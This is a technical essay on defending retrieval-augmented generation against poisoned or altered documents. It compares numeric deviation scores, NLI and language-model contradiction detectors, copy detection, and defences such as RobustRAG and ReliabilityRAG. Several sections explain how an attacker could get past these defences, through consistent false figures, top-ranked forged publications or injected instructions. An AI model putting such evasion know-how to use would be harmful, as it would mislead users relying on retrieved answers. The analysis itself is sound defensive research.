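A stair 900 mm wide complies with an 800 mm minimum, so checking the number against the limit gives the right answer for a stair. But a document that gives the minimum as 900 mm has changed the requirement, and the same check would miss it. One of the forged amendments in He's thesis makes this change. To catch it, software has to compare the two requirements and treat any difference in value or comparator as a conflict. This also helps with strict limits such as "more than 18 m". Because 18 is not more than 18, a check of the number alone could reject the genuine text.

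The subject of a row also needs to include the conditions under which its value applies, because otherwise genuine values would appear to conflict. For example, the official guidance for buildings other than houses gives a minimum escape-stair width of 1,000 mm for a residential institution with up to 150 people, 1,100 mm for an assembly area with up to 220, and 800 mm for any other stair that serves up to 50. Accessibility rules may raise the 800 mm to 1,000 mm.

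An attacker can't override such a table by adding documents to the corpus, but somebody has to build it and update it when the rules change. The table in the thesis covered only 74 of the 150 test questions. After further exclusions, it could settle 67 of them for the attack that targeted the graph.

### How far off is $15,500?

Once software has matched two claims, it can measure how far apart their values are. Let x be the new value and m the median of the values in other sources. In the running example, m is $15,000 because three sources give that figure. The table compares several scores for the altered figure of $15,500, for a change of $1, and for a doubling.

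| Score | x = $15,001 | x = $15,500 | x = $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | $1 | $500 | $15,000 |
| Relative deviation | 0.007% | 3.3% | 100% |
| Log ratio | 0.00007 | 0.033 | 0.69 |
| Distance from the median in units of typical spread | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
| Distance from the mean in standard deviations, with x included | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Difference × 12% tax rate | $0.12 | $60 | $1,800 |
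| Difference, doubled if the taxpayer would underpay | $2 | $1,000 | $30,000 |

A detector can compute the absolute difference, |x − m|, and flag the claim if the difference exceeds a tolerance ε. Patil's algorithm uses such a tolerance, but the paper doesn't give its value. The tolerance must have been below $1 for dollar amounts, since Patil reports catching changes of $1. The right tolerance depends on the unit. A tolerance of 1 is strict for the standard deduction, but it would let an attacker raise a tax rate from 6.2% to 7.2% without being flagged.

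Relative deviation, |x − m| / m, makes quantities of different sizes comparable. However, it treats rises and falls differently, since doubling a figure gives a deviation of 100% and halving it gives 50%. The log ratio, |ln(x / m)|, gives 0.69 for both. It doesn't work for zero or negative values, so it can't score a change from a 10% tax rate to 0%.

These scores ignore how much the other sources normally disagree. A difference of $500 means little if honest estimates vary by thousands. One way to account for this is to divide by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sources from their own median:

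z = |x − m| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. Suppose three sources estimate a cost at $14,900, $15,000 and $15,200. Their distances from the median are $100, $0 and $200, so the MAD is $100 and a new estimate of $15,500 scores about 3.4. If the three estimates were $14,000, $15,000 and $16,500, the MAD would be $1,000 and the same new estimate would score only about 0.34.

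If three sources all list exactly $15,000, every distance is zero and so is the MAD. The formula then divides by zero, whether the new figure is off by $1 or by $15,000. Even a figure that matches the sources gets no score, because the result is 0/0.

Using the mean and standard deviation of all four values avoids the division by zero, but the score may then not reflect how far off an altered value is. If three values are identical and one differs by d, the odd one lies 0.75d from the mean and the sample standard deviation is 0.5d, so the score is 1.5 for any d. A common rule flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean. It would never flag anything here, because a single outlier can trigger it only when there are at least 11 values.

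A designer can instead set a minimum for the spread, but this minimum acts as a tolerance, and the result depends on its value. With a minimum of $1, the altered deduction scores 500. With a minimum of 1% of the median, or $150, it scores 3.3, just under the common cut-off of 3.5.

Official figures normally match exactly across sources. Three tax publications that give the same deduction are repeating one decision, whereas three estimates of a cost can be expected to differ, so any real difference between the publications deserves attention. The software should convert the values to a common format before testing whether they are equal. This step needs care, because a mismatch between "$185.00" and "$185" caused an error in one of Patil's tests.

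A detector can also weight the difference by the harm it would do. Patil defines harm as |x − m| × s, where s is the sensitivity of the question. If s is the taxpayer's tax rate, as in the table, the harm is only the tax lost, not the whole change in the deduction. Where no money is involved, the weights depend on judgement. In the thesis by He, rules that protect life have a weight of 3, matters of compliance or property have a weight of 2, and the rest have a weight of 1. A second, blind rating matched the first on only 91 of 150 questions. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.226.

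The harm an altered value can do also depends on the direction of the change. A deduction that is too high leads people to underpay and risk a penalty, while one that is too low makes them overpay. Making a stair narrower is dangerous, but making it wider only adds expense. The thesis labelled each altered value as loosening or tightening the rule, where that made sense. The doubled weight in the table's bottom row is an arbitrary example of how an agency might use these labels.

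Weighting alerts by harm and by the direction of the change helps people decide which to read first, but it doesn't make a figure more likely to be false. An attacker could get false figures past a detector that ignored changes in the "safe" direction.

### Statements without numbers

Many alterations involve no numbers, such as changing "dependants may claim this credit" to "dependants may not claim this credit". Natural language inference (NLI) is the usual way to compare such statements. An NLI model takes two texts and classifies the first as entailing, contradicting or neutral towards the second. To check a new claim, software can pair it with passages from other documents and look for contradictions.

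As with numbers, two statements can be compared only if they are about the same thing. "The office closes at five" contradicts "the office closes at six" only if both refer to the same office. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested an NLI model on claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER, paired with sentences from the wrong Wikipedia pages. Most of these sentences had nothing to do with the claim, so the correct label was usually "neutral". When the model predicted a different label, it was "contradiction" much more often than "entailment". A detector that gives such a model every retrieved passage will raise many false alarms, so it needs to check first that the passages are about the same entity.

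*Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system with a similar weakness. The system compares each incoming passage with similar passages already in the collection. On FEVER, it wrongly flagged a conflict in 11.3% of the pairs where the evidence supported the claim and in 30.7% of the pairs where the evidence was inconclusive. Its confidence scores didn't help identify these mistakes, because every conflict verdict scored between 0.85 and 0.99, whether it was right or wrong.

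The system did worse on contradictions that had not been planted. On WikiContradict, a collection of real contradictions from Wikipedia, it found 67.4% overall, including 75.2% of the explicit ones and 53.6% of those that required some reasoning. The similarity filter that selects passages for comparison would have discarded some of the pairs, reducing the overall share to 59.5%. Such a filter can discard passages that contradict each other in very different words.

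NLI models can also misclassify rewording as contradiction. *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2026) describes a system that used the language model Solar to compare statements with reports of clinical trials. The system found every contradiction that the organisers had made by changing a number, with a precision of 83%. On statements that expressed the same number in other words, its precision was 47% and its recall 63%. The paper concludes that the model was too sensitive to any change in wording. A different NLI model had the opposite problem in the main experiment of He's thesis, where it returned only neutral verdicts.

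### Language models as contradiction detectors

A general language model can read all the retrieved documents at once, so it doesn't need a separate comparison for every pair (20 documents make 190 pairs). Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) tested how well four models detect contradictions this way in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, a study from Amazon. They built 1,867 sets of documents from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and used Claude 3 Sonnet to introduce a contradiction into 1,167 of them. They then asked each model whether each set contained conflicting information.

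The models missed many contradictions but were usually right when they reported one. Claude 3 Sonnet, when told to think step by step, had the best result, with a precision of 95.1% and a recall of 56.6%. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the sets without a contradiction. The same instruction reduced Llama 3.3 70B's recall from 53.5% to 19.8%.

Contradictions between two documents were the easiest to find, and Llama 3.3 70B detected 89% of them with a plain instruction. Contradictions within a single document were the hardest, and no model found more than 46% of them. An attacker who alters a document in place leaves this kind of contradiction if they change a figure in one paragraph and overlook it in another.

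Some apparent misses may be faults in the data. The study also included contradictions that arise only when a third document is considered, and two expert annotators recognised just 17 of the 40 they saw. Gokul and colleagues left numerical inconsistencies for future work, so their results don't show how often the models would detect a conflict between $15,500 and $15,000.

The Amazon study tested models from 2024, and newer ones do better on similar tasks. In *ConflictScore* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini detected conflicting evidence with a precision of 97% and a recall of 90% across five datasets. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved similar overall scores. Performance varied by dataset. GPT-5.4-mini missed 18% of the conflicts in one dataset, and in another it reported conflicts in 14% of the cases that had none. The datasets differ from those in the Amazon study, so better models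 may not explain all of the improvement.

To save computation, a system can use a small trained classifier and turn to a language model only when necessary. *ConflictRAG* (2026) reports that such a classifier had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 88.7% on contradictions researchers had inserted and 83.4% on naturally ambiguous questions.

### Do models notice a changed number?

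In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) took real claims about quantities from fact-checking websites, with the evidence for each, and changed the numbers in true claims to make them false. A model passed if it called the altered claim false.

The table shows the results for five of the models when the prompt included no examples. The first column gives the share of unaltered true claims that the model failed to accept. The other columns give the share of altered claims that it caught.

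| Model | True claims not accepted | Raised by 10%, in words | Changed by 40–50%, rounded | Random digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.9% | 86.4% | 93.5% | 89.2% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 85.0% | 89.4% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 83.6% | 95.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.7% | 68.5% | 87.7% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.6% | 56.8% | 68.2% | 78.9% |

The 10% changes were the hardest of these for every model, and they are the closest to the tax example, where the change is only 3.3%. This comparison is imperfect because Aarnes and Setty also wrote these numbers as words ("fifteen thousand"). They describe the changes as 10% in their method, but some of their printed examples show larger changes.

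GPT-5 caught more of the 10% changes than Llama 3.3 70B did, but it also failed to accept almost twice as many true claims (first column). Part of its advantage may come from a greater tendency to answer "false".

Showing the models examples of altered claims also led them to catch more alterations but accept fewer unaltered true claims. With these examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode caught 86.9% of the 10% changes, up from 82.6%. The share of unaltered true claims that it failed to accept rose from 28.5% to 36.9%.

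Aarnes and Setty read some of the models' reasoning to find out why they made mistakes. In one case, the claim gave $330,000 and the evidence $300,000. Without examples, the model detected the difference but classed it as minor and accepted the claim. With examples, it classed the same difference as significant. When Aarnes and Setty replaced the digits with # symbols, models often filled in the number from the evidence and then accepted the claim. Without examples, no model detected more than 26% of these cases. The models also tended to treat a misplaced minus sign as a typing error. Overlooking or filling in such errors helps a reader understand a badly typed document, but a detector has to flag them.

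### Where does "10–30%" come from?

Patil argues against using language models to compare figures, partly on the grounds that research shows "error rates of 10–30% on simple comparison tasks". The paper cites no source for this range, and tests of simple comparisons don't support it.

In the closest test, reported in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models which of two numbers was larger. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation, like $15,000 and $15,500. They made errors when one number was in scientific notation, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" GPT-4.1 got 5.8% of these questions wrong and GPT-4.1-mini 7.9%. Seven small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, got between 30% and 50% wrong, where guessing would give 50%. Two of them almost always chose the second number.

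The small models' internal activations contained the information needed to compare the numbers. Yuchi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these activations, and it identified the larger number in 93.5% to 98.9% of cases. Ordinary training on the task raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%.

*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) tested models on comparing two entities by a numerical attribute they had to recall from memory. The models often chose wrongly even when the numbers they gave for the two entities would have led to the right answer. This result has little bearing on Patil's argument, because a RAG system puts the figures in the prompt.

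None of these studies tests the strongest models of late 2026 on altered figures. *ConflictScore* includes the most recent models, but it reports results by dataset, not separately for conflicts about numbers. The miss rates in *NumPert* come closer to Patil's range, at 14% to 43% for the 10% changes in the table above. But those models had to find the relevant figure in a long text and decide whether the difference mattered. The model that accepted $330,000, for example, had noticed that the figure was not $300,000.

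This suggests using a language model to extract the claims and ordinary code to compare the values. The model can recognise the price of a replacement copy without a special pattern, and the code will never treat $500 as minor. Patil proposes a trained language model as a future extractor and notes that the later checks would work unchanged. Patil also estimates that code would take about 1 millisecond to look up a claim, while a language model would take at least 500 to make a comparison. The comparison would still depend on the model copying each figure exactly as it appears in the document, even if it looks like a mistake.

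## When does agreement among sources show that a figure is right?

Once software has extracted comparable claims, it can show that two documents disagree about the standard deduction, but it still has to work out which of them is wrong. Most detectors take the figure that most other sources give and flag any claim that differs. This majority is good evidence only if the sources didn't all get the figure from the same place and the attacker has changed few of them.

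### How RAGShield reaches a verdict

The second version of RAGShield stores every extracted claim in a registry, together with its source. It checks a claim in five steps:

1. It finds the claims in the registry that have the same key.
2. It leaves out any that come from the same source as the claim under test, so that a document can't vouch for itself.
3. It weights the remaining sources by trust and takes the value with the most weight behind it as the consensus value.
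4. It calculates the agreement fraction, which is the share of the other sources that support the claim.
5. It turns that fraction into one of four verdicts.

Patil's algorithm confirms a claim if the agreement fraction is above 0.8, marks it "suspicious" if the fraction is zero, and marks it "disputed" if the fraction lies in between. The fourth verdict is for claims that have no other source to compare with. (The paper's prose gives cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.5 instead, so a claim with support from one source in three would get a different verdict depending on which description a programmer followed.)

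Suppose three equally trusted sources give the standard deduction as $15,000 and an altered document gives $15,500. The consensus value is $15,000 and none of the three sources supports the altered figure, so the algorithm correctly labels it "suspicious".

However, the altered document also counts as a source when the software checks the genuine ones. Each genuine document has two others that agree with it and one that doesn't, an agreement fraction of 2/3, so the software marks it "disputed". The table shows the verdicts for different numbers of sources, assuming all have equal trust and all the altered ones give the same false figure.

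| Genuine sources | Altered sources | Verdict on an altered claim | Verdict on a genuine claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Suspicious (0) | Suspicious (0) |
| 2 | 1 | Suspicious (0) | Disputed (1/2) |
| 3 | 1 | Suspicious (0) | Disputed (2/3) |
| 6 | 1 | Suspicious (0) | Confirmed (5/6) |
| 1 | 2 | Disputed (1/2) | Suspicious (0) |

A figure needs six genuine sources to keep one altered source from casting doubt on the others. Patil's corpus contains only five IRS publications, so if each counts as one source, altering a figure in one leaves that figure unconfirmed in all five.

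### One source against another

When there are only two sources and they disagree, the check can't tell which one somebody altered. Neither claim has another source to support it, so both score zero.

Trust weights don't help when there are only two sources. The software leaves out the claim's own source, so the other source's figure becomes the consensus value whether its weight is 1.0 or 0.1.

If a retrieved passage contains a disputed or suspicious claim, RAGShield then replaces the passage with the most trusted one that contains the consensus value. Suppose the retriever finds the genuine passage. Its claim is suspicious and the consensus value is $15,500, so the rule, followed literally, would replace the genuine passage with the altered one. If the retriever found the altered passage instead, the rule would replace it with the genuine one.

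A third source doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose two sources are genuine and one has been altered. When the software checks a claim from either genuine source, one of the other two sources supports it and the other contradicts it. The software then takes the consensus value from the more trusted of those two. An insider who alters the most trusted document could therefore get the software to replace both genuine passages.

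A disagreement between two sources is still a useful warning, even though the system can't correct the error from the two figures alone. It can show both figures, decline to answer or ask a person to check the original publication.

### Three documents, or one document three times

Suppose three sources each give a wrong figure 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three are wrong is

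0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or one in 8,000. If two of them copy the third, all three are wrong whenever the third is, which is 5% of the time. That is 400 times as often, but a reader sees three matching figures in both cases.

Independent sources can agree on a false figure only if they all make the same mistake. If there are 100 equally likely false values, three independent sources give the same false value only about once in 80 million cases. So when several sources share a false figure, the error probably has a common cause, such as copying or an attacker who planted it.

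Tax publications copy an official figure from one decision, so their agreement is weak evidence that the first person to write the figure down got it right. But a detector of in-place alteration only needs to determine whether somebody has changed a document since its publication. A copy is good evidence for checking this if it dates from before the change and the attacker couldn't alter it too.

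For this kind of detector, the 5% in the example is the chance that an attacker has altered a particular document. Alterations to different documents are independent only if changing one document doesn't make it easier to change the others. Three publications that one employee can edit, or that a publishing system fills in from one database, may change together.

Patil proposes combining the registries of different agencies to get more independent sources. For example, both the IRS and the Social Security Administration publish the Social Security wage base, the maximum annual earnings on which a worker pays Social Security tax. The two agencies probably have separate staff and passwords, which makes altering both documents harder than altering one. But if one agency copies the figure from the other, it will copy any error too.

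### How to recognise copies

Database researchers faced this problem long before RAG. Truth discovery is the study of how to find the correct value when many sources conflict, and one of its central questions is how to keep copied errors from outvoting correct values. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) illustrates this with five sources that list where five computer scientists work, of which only source 1 is right about all five.

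| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Sources 3 and 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington |

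Sources 4 and 5 copied source 3, and source 5 made an error in copying. A simple vote therefore gives the wrong answers for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy.

Shared errors reveal the copying. There is only one correct answer for each researcher, so good sources will often agree on it without copying. There are many wrong answers, so two sources that give the same one probably have a connection. Dong and colleagues turned this into a formula for the odds that one of two sources copies the other:

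odds = α/(1 − α) × [(1 − ε + cε)/(1 − ε)]^t × [(cn + ε − cε)/ε]^f × (1 − c)^d

Here the two sources share t true values and f false values, and they differ on d items. The other letters stand for assumed values: α is the initial probability of copying, ε is how often a source is wrong, n is the number of possible false values, and c is the share of its values that a copier copies.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on data from online bookshops with α = 0.2, ε = 0.2, c = 0.8 and n = 100. With these settings, each shared true value multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared false value multiplies them by about 400, and each difference divides them by 5. If two sources agree on four true values and differ on one, the probability of copying is 9%, but it rises to 97% if one of the four shared values is false.

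The formula depends on which values are false, which the method is meant to determine. The software therefore repeatedly estimates who copied whom, gives likely copiers less weight, and takes a new vote, using each result to improve its next estimate of the copying. Suppose three sources agree, the probability of copying between each pair is 0.4, and c is 0.8. The software gives the sources weights of 1, 0.68 and 0.46, so together they count as 2.14 votes instead of 3.

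In the five-source example, discounting the copiers corrects Dewitt and Halevy. To correct Carey as well, the software also has to give accurate sources more weight. If A is the estimated share of a source's values that are true, its weight is

ln(nA / (1 − A))

With n = 100, a source that is right 80% of the time has a weight of 6.0, and one that is right 99% of the time has a weight of 9.2. Two 80% sources that agree independently therefore outweigh one 99% source.

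The bookshop data contained 24,364 listings from 877 shops, and the task was to find who wrote each book. Dong and colleagues checked the results for 100 of them against the books' covers.

| Method | Books with the correct authors |
|---|---|
| Simple vote | 71% |
| Vote weighted by accuracy | 79% |
| Vote with copiers discounted | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, with partial credit for similar values | 89% |

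The most widely copied shops weren't especially reliable. Dong and colleagues identified ten shops that were each probably copied by more than ten others. A simple vote among those ten gave the right answer for only 58% of the books.

### Does this help with altered figures?

If somebody alters one official document in place, no other source shares the false figure, so there are no copies of it to detect. A simple majority vote then picks the correct figure if there are enough genuine documents. Discounting those documents as copies of one another would make the alteration harder to spot, because their agreement exposes it.

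Copy detection may miss the planted telephone numbers that Globes described, although it seems better suited to this case because thousands of posts repeat the same false number. The method identifies copiers from what they share across many items, but a post with one telephone number gives it only one item to compare. The software also can't treat the match as a shared error until it has rated the number as doubtful. If most posts contain the scammers' number, the first vote may rate that number as correct.

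Two tax guides that both give last year's deduction may share that false value because each is out of date, not because one copied the other. Dong and colleagues note that outdated values occur more often than other errors, and describe an extension that treats a shared error as weaker evidence of copying when the error is common. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) mentions another approach, which compares how sources change over time. A guide that always adopts a new deduction shortly after another guide may well be copying it. The survey also points out that several sources may copy from one original, or copy from copiers, so looking only for direct copying can miss connections. *Data Fusion* (2015) adds that a copier may take only a small part of its data from another source, leaving the two with little in common.

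A simulation in the 2009 study is closer to in-place alteration. Dong and colleagues added false sources to a set of 25, of which only five were independent. Even 1,000 false sources couldn't change a single value if 999 of them copied the other one. But four were enough if one was correct about everything except the targeted value, and the other three copied that false value and only 80% of the rest. An official publication with one altered figure resembles the false source that the others copied, because it is accurate everywhere else. Changing five values in this way took more than 700 false sources, so the method is weakest against an attacker who needs to change only one.

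### What if two figures are merely close?

For numbers, a truth-discovery method can treat a nearby value as partial support. Dong and colleagues first add up the weights of the sources behind each value v to get its confidence, C(v). They then adjust it:

C*(v) = C(v) + ρ × Σ C(v′) × sim(v, v′)

The sum covers all the other values v′, sim(v, v′) is a similarity between 0 and 1, and ρ controls the weight given to similar values. The paper suggests the difference between two numbers as one measure of similarity, although its test compared lists of authors.

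Suppose similarity falls in proportion to the difference between two figures, and ρ is 1, as it was in their experiments. The adjusted confidence then equals the total weight of the sources minus a penalty for each source's distance from v. The method therefore selects the weighted median, which is the value with the smallest total penalty.

The median is sensible for estimates that vary around a true value, but it can be a poor choice for official figures. Suppose five equally trusted sources give the standard deduction as $15,000, $15,000, $15,500, $15,600 and $15,700. A count of exact matches selects $15,000, the only figure that two sources share, but the median is $15,500. An attacker who controls three of the five sources can therefore shift the median without making those sources agree, and the scattered false figures look like ordinary variation.

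### Giving each passage one vote

A RAG system has to write an answer rather than produce a table of values, as truth discovery does. In ordinary RAG, the model reads all the retrieved passages together, so one passage can influence how it interprets the others. RobustRAG, introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), prevents this by having the model answer the question once from each passage and then combining the answers. It uses a majority vote when the possible answers are fixed, as in a multiple-choice test.

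Isolating the passages makes it possible to prove that an attack will fail. Suppose the retriever returns ten passages and the attacker can insert one, which pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine passage. Of the other nine, five support $15,000 and three support $15,500. $15,000 leads by two votes and the attacker controls only one, so $15,000 wins whatever the inserted passage contains. In-place alteration is harder to withstand because each altered passage moves a vote from the correct figure to the false one. The correct figure's original lead must then be more than twice the number of altered passages.

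Free-text answers are more difficult to count because the same answer can take many forms. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from the separate answers, keeps those that occur often enough, and asks the model to answer again from the keywords alone. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues kept a keyword if it occurred in at least

min(0.2 × n, 3)

answers, where n is the number of passages from which the model could answer at all. If all ten passages produce an answer, the threshold is 2, so a figure that occurs in only one of them disappears. If five or fewer do, the threshold is at most 1. A single altered passage then gets "$15,500" into the final prompt, alongside the "$15,000" from the others. With these settings, the filter needs at least six passages that answer the question before it removes a lone false figure.

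Another version adds up, as the model writes, the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token when it reads each passage separately. One passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, which limits its influence.

Xiang and colleagues measured how often they could guarantee a correct answer when one passage out of ten was corrupted. They could do so for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions about the news, 31% to 38% of news questions that required a short written answer, and 26% to 36% of questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches.

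These guarantees are much lower than the accuracy under actual attacks. With Mistral 7B and the keyword method, RobustRAG answered 71% of the written news questions correctly without an attack and 72% under either of two known attacks, but Xiang and colleagues could guarantee correct answers to only 38%. For the other questions, they couldn't rule out that some passage would defeat the system. Ordinary RAG's accuracy fell from 69% to 5% under one attack and to 16% under the other.

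The guarantee drops to zero when five of the ten passages are corrupt. It also depends on the number of corrupt passages rather than corrupt sources, so if software splits one altered publication into several passages that repeat the false figure, each passage counts as a separate vote.

### The largest group that agrees

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) removes suspicious documents and lets the model read the rest together. Here too, the model first answers from each document separately. An NLI model then compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other. The software looks for the largest set of documents with no contradictions between them and gives that set to the language model.

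Suppose a search returns five documents, ranked from 1 to 5. Documents 1, 2 and 3 give the deduction as $15,000, and documents 4 and 5 give it as $15,500. The largest consistent set is {1, 2, 3}, so the model receives only those three. With up to 20 documents, software can check every possible set in milliseconds.

If two sets of documents are equally large, the software chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents. This settles the case RAGShield can't resolve, where one document gives $15,000 and another gives $15,500. Shen and colleagues designed the rule for web search, where it is harder to get a malicious page to the top of the results than to the bottom. An insider who edits an official publication doesn't face that difficulty. If the altered publication ranks first, the software keeps the false figure and discards the genuine document.

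The mathematical guarantee depends on how accurate the NLI model is. If the model never makes a mistake and fewer than half of the documents are corrupt, the largest consistent set contains all the genuine documents and no others. For an imperfect model, Shen and colleagues prove only that the probability of selecting a corrupt document shrinks towards zero as the number of documents grows, provided that the attack affects at most one fifth of the documents and the model's error rates stay below certain limits.

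One of these limits is strict. The probability that the NLI model wrongly reports a contradiction between two genuine answers must be below μ/m, where m is the number of genuine documents and μ is less than 1/2. That means below 6.25% with ten documents, two of them corrupt, and below about 3.1% with 20 documents, four of them corrupt. Shen and colleagues cite their NLI model's accuracy of about 91% on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those figures cover all three NLI labels rather than this particular error, so they don't show that the model meets the condition.

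Shen and colleagues compared their method with RobustRAG. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini and ten documents. In the attacks, one document contained instructions intended to make the model give an answer chosen by the attacker.

| Method | No attack | Attack in the top document | Attack in the lowest-ranked document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
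| RobustRAG (keywords) | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no accuracy when there was no attack, because the model could still read whole documents together. Its advantage over RobustRAG, which reduces documents to keywords, was larger for short biographies, where this reduction discards more information. ReliabilityRAG scored 80.1 out of 100 on the biographies without an attack, and RobustRAG scored 61.2.

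An injected instruction or an invented product name usually produces an answer that plainly conflicts with the others. A deduction of $15,500 conflicts less obviously with one of $15,000, and the method will miss the conflict if the NLI model classifies the two answers as compatible. In He's thesis on building regulations, for instance, the NLI model returned only neutral labels. For numerical questions, a designer could compare the extracted figures directly instead of using the NLI model.

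In a presentation of the method, Shen and colleagues list ambiguous questions and the lack of a consistent majority among its limitations. "How large is the standard deduction?" is ambiguous because one document may give the figure for single filers and another the $22,500 for heads of household. Both figures are genuine, but the software would treat them as contradictory and could discard one.

### When to ignore the documents altogether

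RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG both need most of the retrieved documents to be sound. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds a fallback for cases where most may not be. If the documents contradict each other too much, the system ignores them and tells the model to answer from its own knowledge.

MIRAGE treats every sentence as a claim and uses an NLI model to find support and contradictions between sentences from different passages. Each claim gets a score:

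s(c) = log(1 + n(c)) + α × trust + β × relevance

Here n(c) is the number of claims that support claim c, trust depends on the website, and relevance is the retriever's score. Because of the logarithm, each additional supporting claim adds less to the claim's score. The software then removes claims one at a time, as long as each removal raises the sum of the remaining claims' scores and the support between them, minus the contradictions between them. It also searches for evidence against the leading claims.

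What remains then passes through a gate, which requires a low proportion of contradictions and claims from a minimum number of different websites. The number of websites is a rough measure of independence, since three sites that copied one press release would count as three sources and a collection taken entirely from irs.gov would count as one.

To save time, MIRAGE compares two sentences only if they share enough words. It measures overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the shorter sentence. This can cause it to miss altered figures. "The standard deduction for single filers is $15,000" and "If you are single, enter $15,000" share two of the six words in the shorter sentence, an overlap of 0.33. If somebody changes the second figure to $15,500, the sentences share only "single" and the overlap drops to 0.17. With a threshold between these values, MIRAGE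 would compare the original pair but skip the altered one.

Eletter and colleagues tested MIRAGE on passages that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to contain errors. Some rewrites changed a single fact, such as a year or a count, while others reversed a statement, invented details or framed true statements misleadingly. The instructions called for minimal edits, but a rewrite could keep as little as half of the original wording, and many changes were therefore much larger than one digit.

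The table shows average scores with GPT-4o-mini on four sets of questions that require long answers. The score, from 0 to 100, combines how many of the answer's claims the evidence supports with how much the answer covers. The last column gives the share of questions for which the gate let the model use the documents.

| Passages | Ordinary RAG | MIRAGE | Gate allows documents |
|---|---|---|---|
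| All genuine | 85.3 | 87.6 | 87.2% |
| Half altered | 53.9 | 83.4 | 48.6% |
| All altered | 39.9 | 78.0 | 0% |

The model scored 75.9 without any documents. When every passage was altered, MIRAGE scored about the same because it had discarded all the documents. This is a good result for questions about famous people and well-known subjects. It would be less useful for a question about this year's standard deduction. A model may not have seen that figure in training, so falling back on its own knowledge could replace a forged figure with an outdated one.

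The perfect record in the bottom row also depends on how Eletter and colleagues made the errors. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each passage separately, so the passages were likely to contain different errors and contradict each other. An attacker who put $15,500 in all of them would make them agree. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that their system may treat false information as trustworthy when it is repeated across sources.

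RobustRAG's guarantee disappears when half of the passages are altered. In tests at that level, it did worse than ordinary RAG on three of the four sets of questions with GPT-4o-mini, but better on all four with the smaller model Qwen3-8B. MIRAGE outperformed RobustRAG in every case, but by using an option that RobustRAG doesn't have.

### The promise of 99.5%

Patil gives a theorem for RAGShield under which it detects at least 99.5% of alterations when there are three independent sources. The individual comparisons don't have to be very reliable to reach this rate. Suppose each comparison with a source misses an alteration 17% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three comparisons miss it with a probability of 0.17³, or about 0.5%.

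But when Patil tested detection against a registry with three correct sources, the rate was 83.3%, which matches 20 detections in 24 tests. If the true rate were 99.5%, four or more misses in 24 tests would happen about six times in a million, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

A more likely explanation is that the three comparisons share a step. Before the software can compare the altered claim with anything, it has to extract the figure from the altered document and give it the right key. If it gets this wrong, all three comparisons fail together. Let p be the probability that it extracts the claim correctly and q the probability that a comparison with one source then exposes the change. With k independent sources, the detection rate is

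p × [1 − (1 − q)^k]

More sources bring the part in brackets closer to 1, but the detection rate cannot exceed p. If the software extracts 83% of altered claims correctly, it will detect at most 83% of them, even with a hundred perfect sources.

The theorem may be correct for sources and comparisons that meet its assumptions, but its bound leaves out failures in a shared step, so it doesn't predict how the whole system will perform. If extraction is the weak point, an agency would gain more from improving it than from adding sources.

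### When the reference data are already poisoned

All these comparisons assume that the reference data are mostly sound. Patil states the condition as a majority of correct sources, but if sources have trust weights, those giving the correct figure must also have more total weight than those giving an altered one. The first version of RAGShield gave an agency's publications a weight of 0.8 and public comments a weight of 0.3, so one altered agency publication would outweigh two correct public comments.

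Patil tested both versions of RAGShield with reference data that already contained false documents. The test of the first version, which compared embeddings, measured how many later attacks succeeded.

| Share of the reference documents poisoned | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 1% and 2% | 0% | 0% to 5.2% |
| 5% | 5.7% | 2.2% to 13.8% |
| 10%, 15% and 20% | 12.9% | 6.9% to 22.7% |

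Patil concludes that the system is robust up to 2% poisoning, but the intervals are wide because the percentages correspond to zero, four and nine successes in only about 70 attacks. The results at 2% poisoning are compatible with a true attack success rate of 5%.

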